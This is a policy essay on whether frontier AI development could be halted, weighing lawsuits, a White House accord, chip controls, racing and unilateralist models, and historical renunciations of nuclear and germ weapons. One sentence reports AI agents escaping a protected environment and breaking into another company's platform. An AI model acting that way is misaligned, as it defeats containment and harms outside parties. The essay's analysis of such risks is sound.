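On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

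The advocacy groups suing AI companies rely on a California law against unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence among the five practices the groups call unlawful. According to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with other people's computers. The groups also say they had to divert resources from other work, which matters because the statute requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property.

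Much of the groups' evidence comes from the defendants. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly". It also describes how OpenAI's agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped from a protected environment in July and broke into another company's platform. In the filing for its stock market listing, which the complaint also cites, Anthropic warns that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If Anthropic is right, insurers could not offer full cover at any price, and the compulsory insurance that Joy favoured would work as a ban.

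The groups still have to connect the predictions to a legal duty, because an executive can admit that a technology is dangerous without admitting to breaking the law. By mid-November no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response. An order from a California court would also not stop Chinese laboratories from continuing. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX are being sued for refusing to stop and, in a separate case, for agreeing to slow down.

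The federal government has chosen to regulate how companies behave. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The name is misleading because the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX were to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later.

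The accord is voluntary and forbids neither large training runs nor superintelligence. A company could follow every commitment and still build the system that the signatories of the 2025 statement want to prohibit. However, auditors may catch careless work, and any later regulator could draw on their knowledge of how these companies operate.

### What a halt would cost

In November 2026 Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). About 93 percent of the revenue came from data centres, so customers spent some $108 billion on Nvidia's data-centre equipment in three months, not including most of the cost of buildings and electricity. The International Energy Agency expects data-centre investment of $4 trillion by 2030,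 according to a November report by Asianet Newsable.

South Africa's bomb programme cost about $200 million, which is roughly Nvidia's revenue for four hours. Even if the true cost was five times as high, it would be less than a day's revenue. The programme de Klerk gave up also earned no money, whereas a halt to AI would threaten income that shareholders and lenders already count on.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). In the third quarter it took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), so it spent about $21 billion, more than twice its revenue. Investors accept such losses because they expect better models and more customers. In early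 November, Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest stock market listing ever.

How much of this a halt would destroy depends on what it stops. Under MIRI's draft, OpenAI could go on selling access to its existing models and would save what it now spends on training larger ones. It might become profitable if all its competitors had to stop training larger models too. Nvidia would still sell chips for running models, though probably fewer of them. The investors would lose the growth they have paid for, and the draft accepts costs to industry and financial markets.

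A company that stops alone is in a much worse position, because its customers can leave for a competitor with a newer model. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that some start-ups became nervous as soon as Anthropic and OpenAI promised to slow down. This is the economic suicide that Kurzweil warned of in 2000. The risk of losing customers gives companies a good reason to want a common rule, and the antitrust lawsuit gives them a good reason to want a government to write it.

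### Whether a halt could work

Supporters of a halt can argue that few organisations would have to stop. The November lawsuit names five American companies, and a small number of Chinese laboratories follow them. The chip supply depends on even fewer companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that Nvidia designs, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Large data centres use as much electricity as a town and are hard to hide.

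The United States already uses chip controls against China. Since 19 November 2026 it has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had gained access to Nvidia chips through overseas data centres without importing them. One of them, Moonshot, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times.

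Chip controls can slow down a capable laboratory such as Moonshot, although it still expects to release models. But export rules keep chips from a rival without its cooperation, while a treaty would need the rival's help to find the chips it already has. Chinese officials have good reason to suspect that an American offer to freeze AI is an attempt to keep the American lead. To ease this suspicion, MIRI's draft would give China an equal place on the governing council and let each country run its own checks on the other. These terms might satisfy Chinese officials, but American officials would be harder to persuade because, as Scher and colleagues concede, the plan gives up the American lead.

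They also estimate that an American pause without China would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Opponents of a halt take this as proof that stopping alone is futile. Lifland sees the short lead as a reason to start negotiating at once, since racing ahead cannot give the United States many years for safety research. Nixon gave up germ weapons unilaterally, but he could still rely on nuclear weapons. A country that stopped short of superintelligence would have no such substitute if its rival built it, so Lifland would resume development if the talks failed.

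Open-weight models also make a halt harder. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter the models. The best ones are Chinese and only months behind the leading closed models. A limit on training would stop future open-weight models before anyone could publish them, because their developers need big data centres too. But models already published cannot be recalled, and people can improve them with far less computing than it took to train them. Both of the models that exceed MIRI's limit by four or five times are open-weight, and copies of them exist all over the world.

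Automated research has weakened the case for a treaty more than anything else since MIRI wrote its draft. The draft lets data centres keep running existing models and relies on monitoring a limited number of human researchers. If those models can do AI research themselves, a permitted data centre could be doing forbidden work. Scher and colleagues anticipated this, writing that systems able to automate much of AI development would require controls on running models as well as on training them. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI already speeds up AI development considerably. Under a treaty signed now, inspectors would probably need to know what the chips are computing, which would require access to companies' secrets and perhaps to their customers' data. Supporters reply that every year of delay makes the necessary inspections more intrusive.

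More than a billion people use AI, so banning it outright would be extremely unpopular, but none of the main proposals would take existing models away from them. People would lose future benefits, which could be large. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. Max More had raised the same kind of objection to Joy. Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would forgo benefits, and hope to keep some by exempting narrow systems. They think the remaining benefits don't justify even a 10 percent risk of human extinction. A reader who puts the risk at 0.1 percent could accept all their reasoning about chips and still reject the treaty.

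More also worried about the force that relinquishment would require, and MIRI's draft treaty would give governments broad powers to track researchers, monitor training and centralise computing. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They are comparing the risk that governments might abuse the treaty with the risk that the technology's owners might abuse it, but inspectors would still need limits. Scher and colleagues suggest shared control among countries, narrow legal powers and transparency.

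### Dropping a product and giving up a capability

Organisations often abandon AI projects, usually without any treaty. Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied why in *To Build or Not to Build?*. They distinguish non-development, where an organisation decides not to build a proposed system, from abandonment, where it stops building or using one. They used about 160 academic papers, press reports and other documents to sort the reasons into six groups: ethical concerns, objections from staff or the public, technical trouble during development, changes within the organisation, lack of resources, and legal worries. They then compared these with real cases from a database of AI incidents and a survey of people who build such systems.

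They found that organisations often stop for reasons unrelated to ethics, including too little data, poor performance, high costs and low demand. Few of these apply to the leading AI models, which perform well and have plenty of customers. A company could still run out of money, given OpenAI's losses, but it would more likely sell its technology than destroy it.

A company that drops a product usually keeps the ability to make it. It can withdraw a chatbot today and bring it back next month, because it still has the parameters, the chips and the engineers. This is latent capability, which Sweden had after it stopped planning a nuclear bomb. Chappidi and Singh also list cheaper outsourcing as a reason for abandoning development, in which case the organisation buys what it no longer builds. To give up the capability, a company would have to delete the parameters and stop the research behind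 them, and every other company able to repeat the work would have to do the same.

In the early 1990s, the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year effort to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more applied computing, as the legal scholar Matthijs Maas recounts in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Others kept working on machine intelligence and eventually succeeded.

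Maas thinks historians overlook how often governments and companies have left promising technologies unbuilt, including most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. He found that restraint came more easily when a technology's development was long and uncertain with nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He is still cautious about expecting such restraint with AI, because he judged all three conditions to be weak or absent. Public dislike has grown since he wrote, and an October 2026 AP-NORC poll found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. The other two conditions are even less well met than in 2022, because several competing companies now sell each new model while they develop the next.

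## Who decides, and what refusal costs

Richard Nixon and F. W. de Klerk each ended a weapons programme by ordering their own departments to stop. Nobody can give such an order to every company that develops AI, or to every clinic that could transfer an edited embryo. The table compares who could stop the work in each case, who lost or would lose by stopping, what alternatives they had, and what happened.

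| Case | Who could stop it | Who bore the cost | Substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American germ weapons | The president | Army Chemical Corps | Nuclear and chemical weapons | Programme ended, defensive research continued |
| Swedish bomb | Government and parliament | Armed forces, weapons researchers | Cheap imported reactor fuel, perhaps American protection | No bomb, nuclear power kept |
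| South African bombs | The president | Armscor and the weapons staff | Peace in Angola, renewed nuclear trade | Six bombs dismantled |
| Argentina and Brazil | Two presidents, with military consent | Brazil's army and air force | Mutual inspection, foreign technology | No nuclear explosives, enrichment kept |
| Chemical weapons | Nearly every government | Armies, and companies through paperwork | Other weapons, other products | Declared stocks destroyed, some cheating |
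| Recombinant DNA | A handful of laboratories | Their scientists, for seven months | Other experiments | Pause, then safety rules |
| Heritable genome editing | Governments, clinics and investors in many countries | Start-ups, and a few couples with no other option | Embryo screening, for most couples | Not permitted anywhere, three known births |
| Mirror bacteria | A few funders and laboratories | Scientists who wanted to make them | Conventional chemistry | Nobody has made one |
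| Molecular assemblers | Dozens of governments, many companies | Hardly anyone | Ordinary nanomaterials | No agreement, nobody has built one |
| Advanced AI | The American and Chinese governments, several companies | Investors, companies, future users | Existing models | No halt, one company delayed one model |

The work stopped wherever a single leader could decide. But those leaders also gave up little by stopping and had something else to rely on, so it is hard to tell how much the number of deciders mattered. The chemical weapons ban offers limited evidence on this question. It needed the consent of nearly every government, yet it has largely worked, probably because companies kept almost all their products. The biologists of 1974 had no one in charge either, but they were few and had no products to lose.

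AI would be hard to limit on every measure. Companies in at least two rival countries would have to stop developing new models, and they would lose a great deal of money. Existing models would be a good substitute only as long as no competitor had a better one.

### When everyone has to hold back

Suppose n actors could each do something dangerous, and each holds back with probability q, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them hold back is then qⁿ, which falls quickly as n grows, even when each actor is quite reliable.

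| Number of actors | Chance that all hold back if q = 0.95 | q needed for a 95 percent chance that all hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.990 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.997 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.9995 |

To keep the chance that any of a hundred independent actors goes ahead to about 5 percent, each could have only about one chance in 2,000 of doing so. Similarly, a single government with a 95 percent chance of holding back each year has a 36 percent chance of holding back for twenty years in a row.

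The formula assumes that the actors decide independently, which is not true when one law binds them all. If one parliament governs a hundred laboratories and its ban has a 95 percent chance of restraining all of them, the chance that they all hold back is 95 percent, not the 0.6 percent the formula gives. Real bans fall in between, because one person can break a rule that everyone else obeys, as He Jiankui did. Shared information also makes actors behave alike, though less reliably than a law does. The biologists of 1974, for example, had all read the same letter, and each knew that the others had read it.

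Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed how q can fall below one even when nobody is selfish. In their model, every actor cares only about the common good and goes ahead if it thinks the project would do more good than harm. Each actor's estimate is the true value plus a random error. The actor whose error is most optimistic decides for everyone, so a bad project becomes more likely to go ahead as the number of actors grows. Bostrom and his coauthors called this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the value of the goods.

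For example, suppose a project's true value is −1 and the actors' errors in judging it follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor then has a 16 percent chance of mistaking the project for a good one, so q, the chance that an actor holds back, is 0.84. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is about 50 percent with four actors and 82 percent with ten. One historical example is Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have imported rabbits but had not. The rabbits became the country's most reviled pest.

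Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The actors can pool their information, although they may still disagree afterwards, and sometimes the information is itself dangerous. An actor who cannot consult the others can require a higher estimate of the project's value before going ahead. If the true values of projects also follow a bell curve around zero, each actor should go ahead only with an estimate of at least 0.54 when there are two actors, or at least 1 when there are four. Alternatively, the actors can vote and accept the majority's decision.

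A vote raises the question of who should take part, which Max More put to Joy. Bostrom and colleagues start with the people able to carry out the project, because they are fairly easy to identify. But that group excludes the millions whom the project might affect, and anyone who chose not to acquire the ability because they thought the project was wrong. It may also include a country that intends to go ahead whatever the result. National laws solve the problem only within a country, since the most optimistic government can still permit what the others forbid. The start-up Preventive, for instance, reportedly considered moving its embryo experiments abroad.

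The curse also works against restraint when everyone has to agree to it. If a treaty needed all twenty of its signatories to ratify it, and each had an independent 95 percent chance of doing so, it would have a 36 percent chance of taking effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention works even though a few countries have not joined. A halt to superintelligence could probably work without most countries too, but not without China or the United States.

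Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly favour their advice. Mavericks have done a lot of good, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to the other officials with access to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission against them. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past scholars deferred so much to authority that a bias toward acting alone did some good. Scientists now win prizes for being first, so they may need the opposite correction. The criticism is a good reason not to apply the principle everywhere, but it is weaker for something like a mirror bacterium, where one mistake could be irreversible and a good average record would not help.

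### Racing and the number of teams

Companies also have selfish reasons to go ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a level of care from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. If the winner's level of care is 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of disaster.

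A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that takes slightly less care is more likely to win, and this gain is larger when µ is small, because capability then counts for less. But the team also runs a greater risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one time in n. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so the extra risk matters less to its decision. The teams stop reducing care when the gain and the loss balance, at a care level of µ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

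With µ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams, 80 percent for five and 95 percent for twenty. Halving the enmity (e) removes the danger for two teams and reduces it to 60 percent for five. More teams can lower the danger, however, if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals.

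Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information can increase the danger. When two teams with µ and e equal to 1 know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions. This is a problem for proposals to have outside evaluators measure how fast each company is advancing. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, and the main reason to want evaluators is to support an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

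The model also doesn't let any team stay out of the race, so it can show how dangerous a race might become if talks failed, but not how likely the talks are to succeed.

### A rule for when stopping pays

A simple rule brings in the costs and the penalties. An actor has reason to stop when

b < s·p·H + d·F

Here b is what the actor gains by going ahead, H is the total harm if things go wrong, and s is the share of that harm the actor bears. p is how much the actor's decision adds to the chance of harm, d is the chance of being caught breaking a rule, and F is the penalty.

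A hypothetical project would earn $1 billion but carry a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, ten times the gain. A large state whose citizens would suffer 30 percent of the harm has an expected loss of $3 billion, which exceeds the gain, so it stops even without a penalty. A firm that would bear 1 percent has an expected loss of only $0.1 billion, so it continues unless the expected penalty, d·F, exceeds $0.9 billion.

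If the firm had a one in ten chance of being caught, the penalty would therefore have to exceed $9 billion to deter it. If the firm owns only $5 billion, no fine is large enough, and a government would have to inspect more often or threaten the firm's managers with prison. Under Joy's compulsory insurance, a fair premium would be about $10 billion, so the firm would drop the project.

Without a penalty, the state should stop once it thinks the added risk, p, exceeds about 0.33 percent, but the firm should stop only above 10 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent will therefore think the firm reckless for continuing, although the firm may agree with that estimate and continue because it bears little of the risk.

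The state's decision also depends on whether a rival would go ahead anyway. If there is a 90 percent chance that a rival will cause the same harm, the state's own decision adds only 0.1 percent. Its expected loss falls to $0.3 billion, so it goes ahead. The state would stop if it could be sure that the rival would stop too, and the rival may be making the same calculation. A binding agreement could change both decisions even if neither side changed its view of the danger.

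States that renounced weapons mostly gave up little, because the weapons earned no money and governments often saw little use for them. For a leading AI company, refusal would mean giving up most of the growth that its investors have paid for.

### How often states turn back from the bomb

Nuclear weapons provide the largest set of renunciations. John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that up to 25 more countries might get the bomb within a decade, while his Defense Department expected eight (Knox and Squassoni 2021). Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

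Levite's *Never Say Never Again* gives most of the credit for nuclear restraint to the United States, which created a political climate that encouraged other states to refrain. It also introduced the idea of nuclear hedging, in which a government keeps the option of a bomb open without deciding to build one, much as Tage Erlander did in Sweden. Since such a government may later change its mind, Levite thought policy should aim above all to buy time.

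*Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) counted 32 countries that had at some point been able to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium. Ten of them obtained nuclear weapons, 17 had a weapons programme without obtaining weapons, and five were only ever interested in energy. The paper found that alliances, rivalries and economic capacity better explained which countries acquired the technology than energy needs did. According to the publisher's summary of *Delaying Doomsday* (Mehta, 2020), about three times as many countries have given up nuclear weapons or the pursuit of them as have kept an arsenal.

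Having the technology may even make it easier for a country to stop pursuing a weapon. Mattiacci and Jones found that latent capability makes a country more likely to seek the bomb but also more likely to abandon the attempt, since it can restart more easily. This may lead more governments to renounce weapons, but their renunciations may not last.

Researchers disagree about how outsiders should respond to a country that is pursuing a bomb. In *The Right Tool for the Job*, Petrovics (2021) compared the policies such countries faced each year from 1945 to 2012 with what they did the following year. She counted a roll-back whenever a country closed or scaled down enrichment or reprocessing plants, even temporarily. Roll-backs were rare under any policy. They followed over 12 percent of the years in which a country had a civilian nuclear cooperation agreement and about 5 percent of the years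 in which it had none. They followed 6 percent of the years with nuclear sanctions and 9 percent of the years without them. Countries expanded their plants after 23 percent of the years in which they received military threats and after 14 percent of other years.

The result for threats rests on only 26 cases, six of which ended in expansion. Governments may also offer cooperation mainly to countries already inclined to stop. Mehta is more favourable to pressure. According to a review of her book *Delaying Doomsday* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, she finds reversal most likely when the United States offers rewards and threatens punishment if the work continues. The reviewer objects that fear of attack is one reason countries want the bomb. South Africa fits both accounts, since American sanctions first gave its enrichment plant an extra purpose and later gave the country a reason to disarm.

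Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, later cast doubt on the counts. He argues that intelligence agencies and scholars had often been alarmist, and had seen plans for a bomb where a government had little or no desire for one. A country that never wanted the bomb should not be counted as having renounced it. Argentina and Brazil, where historians still argue over whether a weapons programme existed, show how much a count can depend on the definition.

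The disadvantages of renunciation can also grow long after the decision. About 30 percent of Ukrainians wanted to keep the Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory in 1994, according to *Assurances Are Not Guarantees*. By December 2024, after almost three years of full-scale war with Russia, 73 percent wanted nuclear weapons back.

### Technologies left unbuilt

Matthijs Maas's essay for Verfassungsblog describes a wide range of projects that governments dropped, including radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft, an early Soviet version of the internet and Edward Teller's design for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima. Other inventions arrived late for reasons unrelated to danger. For example, English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

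Maas takes the list as a reason to be less pessimistic about restraint. The list does refute the claim that people always build whatever they can. But most of the abandoned military projects had one government as both owner and customer, and several failed because of their cost or quarrels between officials. They are weak evidence about products that competing companies can sell.

The research group AI Impacts set a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases where somebody could have expected a large gain from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. Jeffrey Heninger investigated three cases, including geoengineering (spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet) and vaccine challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers. The values come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized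 technologies not pursued*.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from climate scientists and environmental groups |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, protests, memories of accidents |
| Covid vaccine challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1,000,000 lives | Cautious ethics boards |

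These figures are rough. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that restricting nuclear power costs tens of billions of dollars a year in some cases, and says only that "many thousands" of lives were lost because challenge trials were not run. Some doctors doubt that the trials would have helped much. In Gavi's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19*, the infectious disease specialist Kirsten Lyke notes that the United States managed to run ordinary trials with 30,000 to 40,000 participants per vaccine.

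A bigger problem is that b is the gain to whoever decides, not the value to the world. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that geoengineering would cost $1–10 billion a year and leave a large country about $10 billion better off. A coastal city could build sea walls for the same money or less, and an oil company might lose customers in the backlash. The temptation for any single actor was therefore perhaps a thousandth of the headline figure. AI Impacts says the biggest reason to doubt its own cases is uncertainty about who could collect the gains.

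Even so, $10 billion a year is a lot to turn down. Scientists had strong influence because they controlled the early research. Until 2006 they published only one or two papers a year on geoengineering. Then Paul Crutzen, an editor of a climate journal, broke the taboo, and by 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. Outdoor experiments remained rare, and governments did not want to spray the atmosphere without doing such experiments first.

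Local authorities can stop such experiments too. The Breakthrough Institute's *Yes, We Should Try to Control the Weather* describes how the city council of Alameda, California, cancelled a cloud-brightening test on city-owned property in 2024. But the start-up Make Sunsets had already released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide over Baja California in April 2022, as Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* reports. A few balloons cannot cool the planet, so the release did little harm.

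AI Impacts also noticed that regulators take the blame when something they approved goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well. Their own b is close to zero, even when society could gain billions. This can make them too cautious, as AI Impacts believes they are about nuclear power, but it also explains how a society can refuse something lucrative. The leading AI companies, by contrast, decide for themselves whether to train the next model, and they collect the revenue.

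A licensing body for AI would take decisions away from the people who profit from them, but its job would be harder than a nuclear regulator's. AI Impacts points out that a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine. Blocking half of all proposed nuclear plants roughly halves the danger, but blocking half of all AI projects might achieve very little if a single system could cause a global disaster.

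### What the lists leave out

Maas thinks lists like his are too short. People remember the weapons that arms control failed to prevent better than the inventions that nobody built. Some governments must also have dropped projects in secret. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, when in fact its developers gave it up because they feared the consequences.

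Other errors make restraint look too common. AI Impacts found its cases by brainstorming, asking around and searching for examples of resistance, a method that will find successes and miss technologies that people tried and failed to stop. Alarmist intelligence about nuclear programmes inflates the number of reversals. A list may also include technologies nobody could build, such as Drexler's assembler. Any restraint that has not yet failed counts as a success, so restraint on geoengineering would have looked like a complete success until the spring of 2022.

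None of these lists can therefore be used to estimate q. That would require a list of technologies that people seriously wanted to stop, drawn up before anyone knew how the attempts would end. The predictions by Kennedy and his Defense Department come close to such a list for nuclear weapons, and most of the feared arsenals never appeared. But the officials were guessing who wanted a bomb, so their list has the same fault that Levite found in later ones.

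## Know-how, and the difference between a weapon and a field

A government can destroy its bombs, but Joy doubted that anybody could destroy the ideas behind them. "Ideas can't be put back in a box," he wrote, because people can copy them freely, whereas somebody has to mine and refine uranium. If he was right, people could use the surviving knowledge to reverse a renunciation at any time.

### Could people forget how to build a bomb?

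In 1995, the Edinburgh sociologists Mackenzie and Spinardi argued in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that this view of nuclear weapons is largely wrong. They accepted that the physics in textbooks will not vanish. But building a weapon also takes tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and from one another. Most people can ride a bicycle, for example, yet few could write instructions that would let a stranger do it. If nobody designed or built a nuclear weapon for about two generations, the skill would be lost even if the drawings survived, and engineers would have to reinvent much of the work. Mackenzie and Spinardi called this loss "uninvention".

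In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie sets out their evidence, beginning with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The physicist Eugene Wigner had warned a friend not to join it, because he thought designing a bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first plan had room for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, mostly because engineering problems that had looked trivial turned out to be hard. In 18 months the staff used more than 20,000 explosive castings in tests and rejected many more.

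The sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories. Designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but still thought a prediction "pretty good" if the actual yield was within 25 percent of it. A new designer needed about five years to become useful. One designer tried to write a secret textbook of the craft but could not. MacKenzie acknowledges that the interviewees had a motive to stress the importance of their own judgement, since many were resisting a ban on nuclear tests.

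The spread of the bomb is better evidence. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. They spent some of that time producing plutonium, so nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. Iraq later bought much of the equipment it needed from Western companies, but was short of skilled people and still had no finished design in 1991.

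Other facts count against the sociologists. Every other country known to have tested a bomb by the mid-1990s, when MacKenzie wrote, seems to have succeeded at the first attempt, which is surprising if the skill is so hard to acquire. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts how, in the 1960s, the American laboratory at Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design a credible bomb from unclassified material, and they succeeded. But they produced only a design, and the Soviet team had started with a better one.

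MacKenzie concedes three points. Everyone now knows that a bomb is possible, so a team that failed at first would keep trying. A group content with a crude weapon might need less skill. And the civilian nuclear industry keeps some of the same skills in use, such as handling and machining uranium. The third point matters most for the countries that renounced the bomb, because nearly all of them kept their reactors. A South African who worked on enrichment in the 1980s was still able to sell his skill to the Khan network two decades later.

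Uninvention is therefore better understood as delay. The delay would give inspectors more time to notice a country rebuilding its arsenal, but it would also weaken the ability to rearm, which some supporters of disarmament hope could let disarmed states deter one another. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes a warning by Christopher Ford, a former American official, that weapons design can be "terribly hard to re-learn" after a long absence. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, adds that a country has to dismantle the materials, the institutions and the meaning people attach to the weapons, as well as the skill.

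South Africa did roughly the reverse of what the sociologists imagined. De Klerk had the programme's papers destroyed, but the people who had built the bombs went on to other jobs.

### Why germ weapons programmes struggled

Biology looks like a harder case for the sociologists, because microbes multiply by themselves and scientists publish most of what they learn about them. But Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, found that collecting the relevant information and expertise did not guarantee success, even for the American and Soviet programmes. Her later book of the same name draws on archives and interviews with scientists from both programmes. It describes the work as slow and expensive, with results that rarely met expectations however much a government spent.

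She gives two main reasons. Living organisms react to their surroundings and to how people handle them, so they behave unpredictably and require more specialised skill. Success also depends on how well scientists learn from one another, which secrecy hinders because people who may not discuss their work can hardly teach it. Civilian experience helps less than one might expect, according to a George Mason University summary of her views (2024), and new tools bring problems that need new expertise. The Georgetown Journal of International Affairs notes that people have predicted since the 1980s that each new technology would make such skill unnecessary.

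Her findings suggest that Nixon gave up more than some bomblets and a factory, because years of shared experience are lost when a team breaks up. But "rarely" allows for exceptions, and Jonathan Tucker judged that the American weapons had behaved fairly predictably in trials, after two decades of work. Most of her evidence also comes from programmes that wanted a dependable weapon, so it is less reassuring about people who would accept an unreliable one. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology has already removed part of the barrier.

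The history of recombinant DNA supports the same conclusion. Only a handful of laboratories could do the work in 1975, but thousands were doing it by 1983. Skill spreads quickly when a field is legal, well funded and has students to train. The need for tacit knowledge is therefore a fair barrier to work that a few people do in secret, but a weak one to a technique that every graduate student learns.

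### When a file or a machine has the skill

Some software replaces skill. For example, a user needs no training in cryptography to run an encryption program. In the 1990s the American government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls, but Sandberg explains in *Differential Technology Development* that these largely failed because algorithms and code are so easy to move. Laboratory equipment can also replace skill, though less completely, since the Iraqis still had to learn how to use what they had bought.

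MacKenzie wrote in the 1990s that tacit knowledge was a major obstacle to artificial intelligence, because nobody could write it down for a machine. Today's AI models learn from examples, so nobody has to write it down. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes using models to put expert tutors' unspoken know-how into words and giving the results to novices as guidance. A skill stored in a model's parameters is not lost when its teachers retire, and anyone who copies an open-weight model copies the skill too.

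Laboratory work also takes manual skill, and the evidence on whether AI helps novices with it is mixed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a trial from the summer of 2025. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks resembling dual-use work in virology. They randomly assigned about half to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, against five of the 76 without it, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The AI group got further on many intermediate steps, however. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from a modest reduction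 to a 2.6-fold increase.

Bad advice from the AI contributed to the failures that some people took as proof that tacit knowledge still protects everyone. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. On one task, the original count had 56 people in the AI group choosing the right materials and only 12 finishing, which made poor manual skill look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, often because the AI had advised the others badly. The 12 who finished are 41 percent of those 29, about double the rate implied by the original count. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

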